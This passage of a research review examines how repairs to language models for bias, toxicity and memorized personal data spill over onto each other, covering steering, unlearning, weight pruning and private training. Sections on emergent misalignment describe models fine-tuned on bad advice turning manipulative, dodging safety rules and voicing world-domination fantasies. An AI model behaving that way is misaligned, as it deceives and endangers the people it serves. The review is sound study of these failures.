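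Chand and colleagues found nearly the opposite, since their edits for one kind of bias often made another worse. The two results are compatible if the representations overlap. Suppose u and v are directions of length 1 for two biases, and an edit removes v from the activations h. The remaining amount of the other bias is

h′ · u = h · u − (h · v)(v · u)

Let h · u be 1 and the overlap v · u be 0.3. If h · v is 2, the edit lowers the other bias from 1 to 0.4. If h · v is −2, the edit raises it to 1.6. An overlap therefore predicts that editing one bias will change another, but not whether the change will be an improvement.

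### Traits that move together

Researchers have found directions for personality traits as well as for biases. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes persona vectors, which they calculate by averaging a model's activations in two groups of responses and taking the difference:

persona vector = average with the trait − average without it

Subtracting this vector while the model runs can suppress the trait. The textbook also cites work that controlled several traits at once by combining their vectors, so at least some traits are fairly separate.

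Other traits tend to change together. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) traces this partly to a "toxic persona" feature in the model's activations. Fine-tuning on a small amount of harmless data could reverse the change, even when the data was unrelated to safety.

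Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for such features in four open models. They used sparse autoencoders, programs that break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They compared models fine-tuned on subtly harmful advice with models fine-tuned on good advice about the same subjects. For each feature, they calculated

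shift = average activation in the misaligned model − average activation in the aligned model

Features for sarcasm, manipulation and attempts to bypass safety rules became more active in the misaligned models, while features for refusal and for the model's role as an assistant became less active. Fine-tuning on bad advice had made 17–35% of answers to general questions misaligned. Steering with a single feature could reduce this rate to about 1% in some models.

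The size of a feature's shift did not predict how well steering with it worked. This is another reason to doubt Ethos's assumption that the largest changes from fine-tuning are the important ones.

The evidence for a common "evil" trait, which would favour a single repair, is mixed. In Gemma 2 9B, the three strongest features each produced a different kind of bad answer to the same prompt: fantasies of ruling the world, rigid rules about gender, and calls for mass mobilisation. This suggests that sexist and domineering language belong to a group of related features rather than a single one. The evaluation did not measure group differences in ordinary answers or check for memorised personal data.

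Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for text that activated these features. They found recurring stories about villains and domination, so the features seem to reflect a common kind of character more than any particular document. Fine-tuning on those human-written documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from the same material did. The form of the text therefore matters as well as its subject.

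*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) gives a further reason for caution. The researchers repeatedly fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on bad and good financial advice. At first, about 40 good examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and the model then resisted a second round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and once the researchers made the lengths similar, a second round of bad advice could misalign the model again. They reproduced emergent misalignment but found no consistent link between it and the sudden changes in weights that earlier work had reported.

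### Toxicity and knowledge have different geometry

If toxicity and knowledge had the same kind of representation, one unlearning method should work on both. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (Atil, Gupta and Passonneau, 2026) compared unlearning toxicity with unlearning dangerous knowledge about biology and computer security. Its method for dangerous knowledge pushes the model's activations on the examples to be unlearned towards a random direction. The same approach reduced toxicity by only 2–3%.

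They then designed a method specifically for toxicity. They trained a probe at each of several layers to find that layer's toxicity direction wᵢ, and minimized

loss = (h₁ · w₁)² + (h₂ · w₂)² + …

where hᵢ is the layer's activation at the end of a toxic text. The loss is zero when every activation is at right angles to its layer's toxicity direction. This method reduced toxicity by 6–24% in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

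Even toxicity doesn't have a single direction throughout a model, which is one reason for using several layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine similarity between the toxicity directions in two layers was usually below 0.5. The comparison of methods is limited because the second method had the advantage of probes trained to detect its target. Dangerous knowledge also differs from personal data because many documents may explain the same fact.

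Memorized passages differ from toxicity even more. Curvature editing, described earlier, relies on evidence that each passage depends partly on weight directions that few others use. Simple geometry shows why a persona vector would be a poor tool for removing them. If 100 abusive replies all shift the activations in one direction, with some random variation, averaging them keeps the shared shift and cuts the variation to about a tenth. But suppose each of N memorized passages has its own direction, at right angles to all the others. The cosine between their average and any one of them is then

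1/√N

With 100 passages, the cosine is 0.1, so removing the average direction takes away only 1% of each passage's component. With 10,000 passages, it takes away 0.01%. A developer who found a direction for "private data" by averaging could remove it and leave nearly every record intact.

Real passages overlap more than this. Reciting them may also depend on shared components, such as the attention head that Eichin and colleagues disabled, even if the model stores each passage separately.

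### A common control over sensitive answers

The most direct evidence linking fairness and privacy comes from how models answer sensitive questions. *The Tug of War Within* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measures "fairness awareness" with questions such as "Are women dumber than men?" and "privacy awareness" with prompts such as a request for someone's home address. Each score is the share of responses that another model judges appropriate.

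Fine-tuning every weight of Qwen2-7B-Instruct on 1,000 good answers about privacy raised its privacy score from 0.741 to 0.827 but lowered its fairness score from 0.668 to 0.365. Adding 1,000 good answers about fairness brought the privacy score to 0.790 and the fairness score to 0.542, still well below the original fairness score.

Qian and colleagues argue that some weights matter for both kinds of answer, so training on one disturbs the other. Their method, SPIN, finds these weights and sets them to zero without further training. It gives each weight W an importance score:

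importance = average of |W × ∂L/∂W|

L is the loss on an example answer, and ∂L/∂W is how fast the loss changes with the weight. The score estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were set to zero. For example, a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.02 scores 0.01.

SPIN calculates the scores separately on fairness and privacy examples and takes the highest-scoring weights from each set, which for most models is one weight in every two million. It then zeroes the weights that appear on both lists, except any that also matter for ordinary instructions. The paper calls them "neurons", but they are individual weights. In a part of Mistral-7B with 59 million weights, SPIN zeroes about 30.

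| Model | Score | Original | Fine-tuned on both topics | SPIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | Fairness | 0.668 | 0.542 | 0.750 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | Privacy | 0.741 | 0.790 | 0.845 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Fairness | 0.623 | 0.557 | 0.634 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Privacy | 0.664 | 0.779 | 0.715 |
| Vicuna-7B | Fairness | 0.550 | 0.405 | 0.578 |
| Vicuna-7B | Privacy | 0.376 | 0.530 | 0.441 |
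| Llama2-7B-Chat | Fairness | 0.739 | 0.548 | 0.775 |
| Llama2-7B-Chat | Privacy | 0.750 | 0.676 | 0.843 |

SPIN raised both scores in all four models, though fine-tuning raised privacy more in Mistral and Vicuna. Zeroing random weights did not reliably help. The researchers found a similar pattern with toxic requests. Fine-tuning Qwen on privacy lowered its score on those requests from 0.672 to 0.450, while a version of SPIN for privacy and toxicity raised that score to 0.719 and the privacy score to 0.816.

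The fine-tuning results don't clearly show a conflict between fairness and privacy. Fairness fell in all four models even though half of the training examples were good answers about fairness, and in Llama2 both scores fell. Fine-tuning may have weakened the models' earlier safety training, and the new privacy examples may have made up for the loss in privacy in three of them. Fine-tuning on the same number of harmless, unrelated answers would test this.

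It is also unclear what the zeroed weights did. Setting a weight to zero changes the loss by about −W × ∂L/∂W, which can be positive or negative. SPIN takes the absolute value, so it treats weights that help produce a good answer the same as weights that hinder it. SPIN also worked when the examples were bad answers instead of good ones. It may therefore be removing weights that make the model more likely to comply, rather than weights that store anything about fairness or privacy.

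After SPIN, Qwen used phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot" more often. A model that declined every question in the test would get a perfect score for both fairness and privacy. The edited models kept their scores on general ability tests, but a better check would be to ask harmless questions about race, or about addresses that are meant to be public. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether a model understands an issue or is merely sensitive to it.

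Neither score measures memorization or unequal treatment. A model could refuse a direct request for Peter W.'s phone number but recite it when given the opening of a web page that contains it. It could also say that women are as intelligent as men, then write a weaker reference letter for Kelly than for Joseph.

Other work also suggests that the three harms share a control. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) found that weakening a model's refusals of general safety requests also weakened its refusals on bias, privacy and, to a lesser extent, toxicity. Weakening refusals on cybersecurity had little effect on those three. The effect spread more between topics with more similar representations, though the researchers compared only two starting topics.

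Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, found that a very small set of weights contributes to models' compliance with several types of harmful request, including hate speech and privacy violations. Disabling weights identified using one type also reduced harmful answers of other types. The models could still recognise harmful requests and explain the risks.

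### Is only the control shared?

The results on sensitive requests could reflect how developers train chatbots. Safety training teaches a model to decline requests for insults, stereotypes and home addresses in much the same way, so the model may well develop a common mechanism for declining them. Orgad and colleagues found that the weights for harmful answers were easier to separate from other abilities in models with safety training. Further training on harmful examples largely restored the behaviour, so much of the underlying knowledge was still there. On this view, the three harms have a common control because safety training created one, and its existence is weak evidence about how the model stores them.

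A common refusal mechanism can't explain everything, because GPT-2 has no safety training, yet its racial bias also fell when Lu and colleagues made it unlearn hate speech about women. Nor can it explain why the small models became less biased without toxic sentences in their training data. Emergent misalignment also seems to be separate from the control over harmful requests, since disabling the weights that Orgad and colleagues had linked to harmful answers did not reduce it. Bias and toxicity therefore probably overlap in what the model learns, especially when the bias takes the form of demeaning statements. There is less reason to expect an overlap when the bias is a difference between two polite reference letters.

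A brief search found no similar evidence for memorized personal data, as no study turned up that removes memorized text from a model and then measures its bias or toxicity. One test would be to apply the curvature edit to OLMo-2 and run StereoSet before and after. A widespread stereotype should mostly survive, because the edit keeps the directions that many passages use. If the stereotype score fell sharply while the language modelling score held steady, that would suggest memorized text and stereotypes share more of a mechanism than the present evidence indicates.

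## How repairing one harm changes the others

A developer who repairs one harm in a model also releases any side effects of the repair. Researchers call it entanglement when changing one behaviour unintentionally changes another. Some entanglement between bias and toxicity is likely because they overlap, but we can't tell from the overlap whether the side effects will be good or bad.

Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *One Risk Down, Another Up*, ran the broadest test so far. They compared 32 repaired models with the originals. They made 18 of these themselves by applying six methods to three models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, and other researchers had released the remaining 14. Each repair targeted safety (harmful answers, including toxic ones), fairness or privacy. For every risk that a repair did not target, they calculated

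relative change = (score after − score before) / score before

If a model leaks 10% of the addresses tested before a repair and 12% after it, the relative change is +20%. The table shows the number of statistically significant changes in the 18 models the researchers made.

| Target of the repair | Risk measured | Got worse | Got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Fairness | 2 | 8 |
| Safety | Privacy | 7 | 9 |
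| Fairness | Privacy | 14 | 2 |
| Fairness | Safety | 8 | 6 |
| Privacy | Fairness | 5 | 6 |
| Privacy | Safety | 6 | 6 |

Debiasing stands out because it usually made privacy worse. Meng and colleagues ran each model five times with different random seeds, but they did not repeat the repairs. A statistically significant result therefore shows only that a particular repaired model differs from its original, and a second attempt at the same repair might turn out differently.

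Ordinary fine-tuning may also account for part of the damage. In four cases where a repair had raised another risk, the researchers trained the original model a similar amount on maths problems instead. The risk fell in two cases. In the other two, it rose about 30% as much as it had after the repair.

The measures cover only part of each harm. One of the three privacy measures tests memorization by asking the model for email addresses from the public Enron email collection. The fairness measures test whether a model recognises stereotypes, agrees with them or answers loaded questions, but none compares how it treats two groups.

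### Making a model less toxic

Detoxification can make a language model worse at predicting harmless text that mentions minority groups. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2 Medium and measured its perplexity on harmless tweets. With one method, which adjusts the model's activations using a toxicity classifier, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on tweets in mainstream American English and 4.3 on tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

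Stronger detoxification widened the gap in perplexity between African American English and mainstream English. GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on African American English, and at the strongest setting of another detoxification method, it was almost 400 times as high. Crowdworkers also compared the detoxified models' continuations of 100 tweets with those of the original GPT-2. The detoxified models stayed on topic less often when the tweet was in African American English.

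*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* describes a similar problem in a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on filtered web text. The strictest filter kept only 22% of the documents. Filtering created new gaps in loss between groups and widened old ones. Without filtering, the model's loss was almost the same on sentences about female and male actors (3.414 and 3.412), but filtering raised it more for female actors. Text about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss of any ethnic group before filtering and the largest increase after it.

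Both papers trace the problem to the labels used to train toxicity classifiers. Annotators who don't know African American English often mistake it for abuse. Many abusive comments also target minorities, so words for those groups are unusually common in abusive text. Suppose 300 of 1,000 comments containing "gay" are abusive, compared with 5% of all other comments. A classifier that relies on the word would give all 1,000 a score of 0.3. A filter with a threshold of 0.2 would delete them all, including the 700 harmless ones.

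The same error distorts measurements of whether the filtering worked. Of the strictly filtered model's outputs that the Perspective API still scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". By the API's scores, the model was also more likely to produce toxic text after tweets in African American English than after tweets in mainstream English (22% against 14%, with 25 tries per tweet), but human raters found no clear difference.

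A small rise in loss doesn't prove that a filter is fair. Suppose a filter checks finished texts and accepts each text x with a probability of at least ε. The filtered model then produces x with a probability of at least ε times the original, so for a text of n tokens,

increase in loss per token ≤ −(ln ε) / n

A filter that blocked 99% of texts about female actors would have an ε of 0.01. On a 50-token text, the loss would rise by at most 4.6/50, or about 0.09, per token, even though the model would hardly ever write about female actors.

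Trhlik and colleagues made small models less biased by removing toxic sentences from the training data. That seems to conflict with the results above, but the two measures are different. Deleting hostile text about a group can weaken the stereotypes a model learns, but the model can get worse at writing about the group if harmless text is deleted too.

### Correcting a biased toxicity label

If bad labels cause the damage, a developer could try to correct the classifier. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning Under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, tested this on the opposite error, toxic sentences labelled as harmless. They trained a classifier on ToxiGen, a collection of toxic and harmless statements about various groups, but labelled every sentence about LGBTQ people as harmless. They then tried to make it unlearn the wrong labels on the toxic sentences without changing how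 it classified the harmless ones.

Their method first raises the loss on the mislabelled sentences while holding it steady on sentences about other subjects. This also damages the classifier's performance on harmless sentences about LGBTQ people, so a second stage retrains it on those. Keeping the average loss on the mislabelled sentences (the forget set) constant during this stage does not ensure that each one stays forgotten. If two of them each have a loss of 3, retraining could change the losses to 0.1 and 5.9. The average would still be 3, but the classifier would again assign a 90% probability to the first sentence's wrong label.

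Cheng and colleagues therefore also penalise changes in the spread of the losses. They sort the losses from before and after, pair them up, and calculate

distance² = average of (loss before − loss after)²

In the example, the distance is 2.9 even though the average hasn't moved. The table gives results on held-out sentences.

| Method | Toxic sentences about LGBTQ people called harmless | Harmless sentences about them called toxic | Accuracy on other sentences |
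|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 78.1% | 4.5% | 85.6% |
| Gradient ascent | 43.8% | 33.4% | 76.4% |
| SalUn, an earlier method | 12.4% | 42.4% | 81.1% |
| GDR, an earlier method | 19.8% | 16.1% | 85.5% |
| Cheng and colleagues' method | 14.3% | 14.1% | 85.2% |

The new method gave the best balance, but it still tripled the share of harmless sentences the classifier labeled toxic. A developer who used the corrected classifier to filter training data would lose more harmless text about LGBTQ people than with the original classifier. The experiment did not test this filtering, and the classifier does not generate text.

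### Newer safety repairs

In newer models, the side effects of safety training depend on the method. Meng and colleagues examined five models that developers had made safer with preference training, including a Llama 2 model trained specifically to be less toxic. Agreement with stereotypes fell in all five, by 20–61%. Leakage of Enron addresses fell in four, by 3–29%, and rose by 2% in the detoxified Llama. A model that declines more requests after training would show this pattern even if it still stored every address it had memorized.

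Unlearning harmful answers had less predictable effects. Agreement with stereotypes fell by 17–60% in the three models that the researchers repaired, but rose by 57% and 156% in two released by others. Privacy leakage rose in four of the five models and did not change in the fifth.

Asking a model directly for private information could miss an increase in leakage. After unlearning, a small Llama model complied with 31% fewer of these requests but revealed 13% more email addresses when the researchers tried to extract them. A Mistral model's compliance with direct requests stayed the same, while its leakage rose by 60%.

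### Debiasing and private training

Evidence that debiasing can expose training data dates back to experiments on GPT-2. In *Trade-Offs Between Fairness and Privacy in Language Modeling*, Matzken, Eger and Habernal (2023) fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium on about 3.6 million sentences from books by unpublished authors. To reduce gender bias, they tried adding copies of the text with the genders swapped (counterfactual data augmentation) and using dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the model during training. They also combined each method with differential privacy.

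They measured leakage with a membership inference attack, which tries to work out whether a sentence was in the training data. For a sentence x, the attacker calculates

ratio = Pr(x | original GPT-2) / Pr(x | fine-tuned model)

A low ratio means fine-tuning made the sentence much more probable, so the attacker guesses it was in the training data. Recall is the share of training sentences that the attacker identifies. The gender score in the table is the percentage of job-related sentence pairs in which the model prefers the male version, so 50 means no overall preference.

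| Training | Attack recall | Stereotype score | Gender score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | – | 66.2 | 43.7 | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.060 | 66.5 | 59.1 | 17.8 |
| Augmentation | 0.076 | 66.2 | 55.1 | 18.0 |
| Dropout | 0.060 | 66.9 | 66.6 | 18.1 |
| Private training | 0.057 | 66.2 | 43.6 | 91.2 |
| Augmentation and private training | 0.029 | 66.1 | 43.7 | 34.4 |
| Dropout and private training | 0.050 | 66.2 | 43.7 | 91.2 |

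Augmentation alone raised the attack's recall from 0.060 to 0.076, while augmentation with private training lowered it to 0.029. Matzken and colleagues suggest that this fall is partly an artefact, because swapping the genders changes a sentence's loss even without training. The attack was also weak throughout. The researchers allowed it to wrongly flag up to 10% of sentences outside the training data, and if it came close to that limit, picking sentences at random would have found more training sentences. A phone number that appears in both the original and swapped versions of a sentence also gets only the weaker formal guarantee of group privacy.

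The privately trained model had the same two bias scores as the original GPT-2, but training had hardly changed it. Its perplexity on the books was 91, compared with 18 after ordinary fine-tuning. One likely reason is that each private update used 256 passages instead of 16, so the model received a sixteenth as many updates at the same learning rate. The experiment therefore can't show whether a model that learns a substantial amount under differential privacy picks up more or less bias.

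Private training can still be unfair to small groups. Matzken and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov, who found that it made classifiers less accurate for groups with little training data. For example, a sentiment classifier did worse on tweets in African American English. The cause is clipping, the limit that private training puts on each example's update:

clipped update = update × min(1, C / length of the update)

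Suppose 95 examples from a large group each produce an update of length 1, and 5 examples from a small group, which the model finds harder, each produce one of length 4. The small group contributes 20 of the total length of 115, or 17%. If clipping limits each update to length 1, the small group's contribution falls to 5 out of 100, or 5%. The added noise then obscures more of that smaller contribution.

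Matzken and colleagues argue that this doesn't apply to gender stereotypes, which are common in text and easy to learn. That is plausible, but lower accuracy on a minority dialect is also a distributional harm, and a stereotype score doesn't detect it.

In a newer test of private training, Meng and colleagues compared a privately fine-tuned Llama 2 model (ε = 8) with one fine-tuned in the ordinary way. The private model agreed with stereotypes 19% more often, and its average toxicity score was 1.5% lower. This is a single pair of models, so it is weak evidence either way.

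Leakage of Enron email addresses rose in eight of ten debiased models, by up to 40%. The largest increase came from debiasing a Mistral model with DPO, although DPO for safety had reduced leakage in all three models tested. The training examples may therefore matter more than the method, but the base models also differed. The leakage test's prompts also include real names and addresses as examples, and company addresses often follow from the employee's name, so a model that got better at copying the pattern would seem to have memorized more.

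Debiasing also raised average toxicity scores in nine of the ten models, by at most 9%. Three of the ten were debiased with a method based on task vectors, the approach Ethos builds on. In those three, toxicity rose by 2–6%, while leakage rose by 12% and 19% in two and barely changed in the third. Gao and colleagues did not run these checks on Ethos, but the results are no evidence that subtracting one harm also reduces the other two.

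*Debias-SparseGPT* (2026) reports a more favourable result for a method that shrinks a model by removing weights while limiting bias. On 1,200 prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*, models shrunk this way gave fewer unsafe responses than models shrunk by the ordinary method, in all three model families. The comparison doesn't show whether they also gave fewer than the original, full-size models.

### What unlearning private text does to bias and toxicity

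In Meng and colleagues' tests, the effect on toxicity depended heavily on the unlearning method. NPO, the loss that BiasUnlearn uses, raised toxicity by 9–19% in all three models. A method that pushes activations towards a random direction changed toxicity by −5% to +2%. Under both methods, agreement with stereotypes rose in some models and fell in others. Of four released models that had unlearned news articles, three became 21–34% more toxic and one became 23% less toxic.

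The effects vary in direction more than one would expect if memorized text and toxicity shared a mechanism. To find a cause, Meng and colleagues looked for neurons that lower one risk and raise another when more active. They then repeated five repairs while freezing the weights of 52 to 165 such neurons. This reversed 35% to 196% of the unwanted increase in risk, where a figure above 100% means the risk ended below its original level.

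Freezing neurons could be a practical way to limit side effects, as SPIN was for the trade-off between fairness and privacy. But Meng and colleagues chose the neurons by their effect on the probability of a single word, such as "Yes" or "Sure", so these neurons may be ones that make a model agreeable. That would be consistent with a shared mechanism controlling its answers. None of the five cases involved memorized addresses.

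### Preference training for general helpfulness

Preference training can have different side effects when it doesn't target safety specifically. Li and colleagues trained four models of up to 7 billion parameters on about 100,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for helpfulness and harmlessness. They tested each model before training, after supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers, and after RLHF or DPO.

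| Measure | After supervised fine-tuning | After RLHF or DPO | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Slight rise | Slight fall | About level |
| Agreement with stereotypes | Most of the rise | Little further change | +150% |
| Revealing a user's secret | Little change | Most of the rise | +12% |

The last two measures test only whether the model agrees with a stereotyped claim or repeats what the user has just told it in confidence, so they do not test for unequal treatment of groups or memorized data.

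Agreement rose mainly when the models learned to imitate good answers, while disclosure rose mainly when they learned from comparisons. Li and colleagues suggest that a growing tendency to go along with the user explains both increases, but if that were the full explanation, the two should have risen at the same stage.

### Steering

Steering can also affect more than its target. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, tested five steering methods on three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. For a test on which accuracy goes from y to y′, they calculated

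effectiveness = (y′ − y) / (1 − y)

entanglement = √(average of (y′ − y)² over all the other tests)

If steering raises accuracy on a bias test from 90% to 91.5%, its effectiveness is 15%. The square in the second formula means that entanglement counts improvements as well as damage, so a high value isn't always bad.

Steering against bias never reached an effectiveness of 20%, perhaps because the models already did well on the tests. But it changed how often two of the models stated falsehoods or contradicted the text they were given. Steering a Llama model to stick to the text in its prompt made it agree with toxic statements about groups far more often.

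Reducing one form of bias could also increase another. Siu and colleagues measured implicit bias with multiple-choice questions that invite stereotyped answers, and explicit bias by asking models whether they agreed with toxic statements about groups. In Qwen-2.5-7B, steering that acts only on certain prompts reduced implicit bias but could increase explicit bias. Chand and colleagues found similar spillover between biases about gender, race, religion and profession. The trade-off in Qwen also crosses from one type of harm to another, because agreeing with a demeaning statement is a stylistic harm rather than a distributional one.

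Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) found in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* that checking whether two steering directions are similar before using either is a poor precaution against side effects. They steered three models towards about 50 behaviours each, and another model scored the outputs for 67 behaviours on a four-point scale. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of steered and scored behaviours showed a side effect, with a median size of 0.20 to 0.25 points. Random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points.

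Similarity between directions explained at most 23% of the variation in these effects. One reason is that similarity is symmetric, while side effects often are not. Steering one model to be thorough made it admit uncertainty more often, but steering it to admit uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, the two effects had opposite signs in 18–26% of cases. Ong and colleagues predicted side effects better by estimating how a change would spread through the model's later layers. In 68–78% of cases, they correctly predicted whether a large side effect would be a rise or a fall, without steering the model first.

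Stronger steering generally causes larger side effects. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models, using 500 target concepts and measuring fluency, ability, social bias and other qualities. No activation-based method expressed the target more strongly than a well-written prompt without also doing more damage overall. The targets were general concepts, not harms, so a prompt may not be the best way to reduce bias, but it is an easy alternative to test first.

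### Repairs and their side effects

In the table, "target" marks the harm a repair is meant to reduce, and "untested" means none of the studies in this section measured the effect.

| Repair | Bias | Toxicity | Memorized data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering or steering out toxic text | Mixed: worse on minority dialects and topics, but weaker stereotypes in small models | Target | Untested |
| Preference training for safety | Improved: less agreement with stereotypes | Target | Improved in four of five models |
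| Unlearning harmful answers | Mixed | Target | Worsened in four of five models |
| Debiasing by fine-tuning or editing | Target | Mixed: slightly worse in nine of ten models, better in a test of pruning | Worsened in eight of ten models |
| Steering against bias | Target | Untested, though agreement with toxic statements sometimes rose | Untested |
| Private training | Mixed: little evidence on stereotypes, lower accuracy for small groups | No clear change in one model | Target |
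| Unlearning private text | Mixed | Mixed | Target |
| Preference training for general helpfulness | Worsened: more agreement with stereotypes | Mixed: small changes in both directions | Untested, though models revealed more of users' secrets |

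## What the phrase "undesired knowledge" assumes

The mixed side effects are a reason to examine the argument for a single kind of repair. Researchers who speak of "undesired knowledge" rarely state that argument in full, but methods such as Ethos depend on something like the five premises below. The table shows how well each premise holds for each harm.

| Premise | Memorized personal data | Toxicity | Bias |
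|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The model contains an item that causes the harm | Mostly true | Partly: the cause is a widespread disposition | True of demeaning claims, doubtful for unequal treatment |
| 2. Examples can pick the item out | True if the developer finds every copy | Mostly true | Only by comparison with other examples |
| 3. A method can separate the item from what should stay | Partly | Partly | Not if the association is accurate |
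| 4. The repair succeeds when the item is gone | True | True of the behaviour, false of the knowledge | False: the model has to get a rate right |
| 5. General tests of ability measure the damage | False | False | False |

If all five premises held for all three harms, a developer could run the same removal program on a folder of phone numbers, insults or stereotypes, then use one test to check that the items were gone and another to check the model's general ability.

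### Facts, associations and dispositions

A model that can reproduce Peter W.'s phone number has knowledge in a fairly ordinary sense. His number is a fact about a person that can be stated in one sentence, and changing a digit would make that sentence false.

The link between "nurse" and "she" is a statistical association, and it may be accurate. If 90% of a country's nurses are women, a model needs that figure to answer a question about the workforce, but the figure does harm when it leads the model to call a male nurse "she". The philosopher Jessie Munton (2019) argues in *Beyond Accuracy* that people can hold an accurate statistic about a group and still be wrong about where it applies. Someone might know what percentage of nurses are women but assume it reflects women's nature, and so expect it to hold in every country and century. If the model's mistake is of this kind, deleting the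 statistic removes a true answer and doesn't teach the model where the statistic applies.

Other stereotypes are false, such as the claim that women can't drive. "Knowledge" is an odd word for a false claim, but the first premise fits this case better, because a developer can want the model never to assert such a claim.

Toxicity is mainly a disposition to speak abusively. A person can know every slur in a language and never use one. Philosophers disagree about why slurs offend. Christopher Hom (2008), in *The Semantics of Racial Epithets*, argues that the insult is part of the word's meaning, while Luvell Anderson and Ernie Lepore (2013), in *Slurring Words*, argue that slurs offend because they are prohibited, whatever they mean. If Hom is right, a model that understands a slur knows what is derogatory about it, which helps it translate or moderate text. If Anderson and Lepore are right,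 a model needs to know which words are prohibited in order to avoid them. On both accounts the knowledge is useful, and the harm comes from using the word against someone.

Facts and dispositions also seem to behave differently inside models. Atil and colleagues cite a 2025 study which found that turning a raw model into a chatbot hardly changed where the model stored facts, but substantially changed the directions in its activations linked to refusing requests.

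"Knowledge" can fairly be read as shorthand for whatever in the weights produces the bad output. On that reading, the first premise is true in most cases. Subtracting a toxicity direction makes a model less toxic, so its toxicity has a cause in the weights that a developer can change. But correct arithmetic also has a cause in the weights, so the premise doesn't imply that the cause is a separate item, or that bias, toxicity and privacy leakage have similar causes.

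### Finding examples

A developer can find a phone number partly by its format. *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), from the European Data Protection Board, a body of EU privacy regulators, recommends filters that detect phone and social security numbers this way during data collection. Other personal data have less obvious boundaries. Bogen and colleagues ask whether a request to delete someone's photos should cover family pictures, or pictures where the person is only in the background.

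Abusive comments are easy to collect, and it doesn't much matter which ones a developer uses, because thousands of others would teach the model the same insults.

Bias is harder, because a sentence that calls a tired nurse "she" isn't biased by itself. Bogen and colleagues argue more generally that developers can remove individual pieces of data before training but can't delete a pattern that a model has learned across many of them. Their example is CommonCanvas, an image model trained only on openly licensed pictures. It could still draw something very like Mickey Mouse, because the training set included people's own photographs of him.

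Contrasting pairs can avoid this problem, since harmless phrases such as "He is" and "She is" are enough to find a direction for gender. But the model needs information about gender to continue "The woman said that" correctly, so the developer still has to specify which uses of it are wrong.

### Separating the item from its surroundings

In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (July 2026), Yang and Yeung tested whether undesired knowledge can be separated from the rest, in conditions that should have made it easy. They taught small open models some made-up facts to forget and others to keep, then applied several unlearning methods. Methods that train against chosen sentences, including gradient ascent and NPO, mostly suppressed only the wording they had trained on. When the facts were rephrased, 77–87% of the models from these methods still showed signs of knowing them. Task vectors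 extended the forgetting to new wording, but they damaged the facts the models were supposed to keep.

Toxicity is difficult to fix because the information is spread widely through the model. Atil and colleagues examined the toxicity direction in one layer of a Llama model and found that many dimensions contributed to it, with no small group dominating. They conclude that changing a single neuron is unlikely to be enough.

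The wider system may also need the information that a developer wants to remove from the model. A filter that blocks Peter W.'s number has to store the number or something derived from it. Bogen and colleagues describe how Facebook once asked users to upload intimate images of themselves so that it could detect and remove copies.

Better methods may solve some of these problems. Separation is a matter of degree, and a developer can accept a little damage in return for a large reduction in harm. Earlier results support this, since removing the part that a toxic task vector shared with harmless ones made the edit both more effective and less damaging. But when the harmful knowledge and the useful knowledge are the same accurate association, no method can remove one and keep the other. A model that no longer knows what proportion of nurses are women can't use that fact to answer the question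 about the workforce either. The only alternative is for the model to learn to use the proportion in some contexts and ignore it in others, which changes its disposition.

### The retraining standard

Researchers commonly judge unlearning by comparing the result with a model retrained without the forget set. Let A be a training procedure, D the training data and F the forget set. Training involves chance, so A(D) is a distribution over possible models. An unlearning method U meets the standard exactly if

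U(A(D), F) has the same distribution as A(D without F)

For Peter W., F is the six pages, and every term in the formula is well defined. The retrained model would produce his number only by chance.

"The model trained without bias" could mean several different models, depending on how a developer changes the training data. The developer could balance the nurse corpus by deleting or adding sentences, or could rewrite every sentence with "they". "The model trained without toxicity" is clearer, because a developer could delete every text that a classifier flags as toxic. But that model might be worse at recognising abuse, so the developer may not want it.

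Even for a fact, the standard doesn't fully specify what the model should do instead. Liu (2024) asks in *Machine Unlearning in 2024* who a language model should think Joe Biden is, if not a politician. The model might say it doesn't know, or it might confidently give a wrong answer. Researchers often can't predict which a retrained model would do.

Yang and Yeung examined the standard itself using nine models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, with five random seeds each, for a total of 45 cases. For each case, they built a reference model by repeating the training without the facts to be forgotten. They then compared 820 unlearned models with these references.

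They first found that retraining doesn't produce a unique result. When they rebuilt the reference, the loss on one fact in ten shifted by more than 0.93 in a typical model family, and by more than 2.92 in the least stable one. A shift of 0.93 changes a probability by a factor of about 2.5. A single retrained model is therefore one sample from a distribution, and a developer has to allow for the spread.

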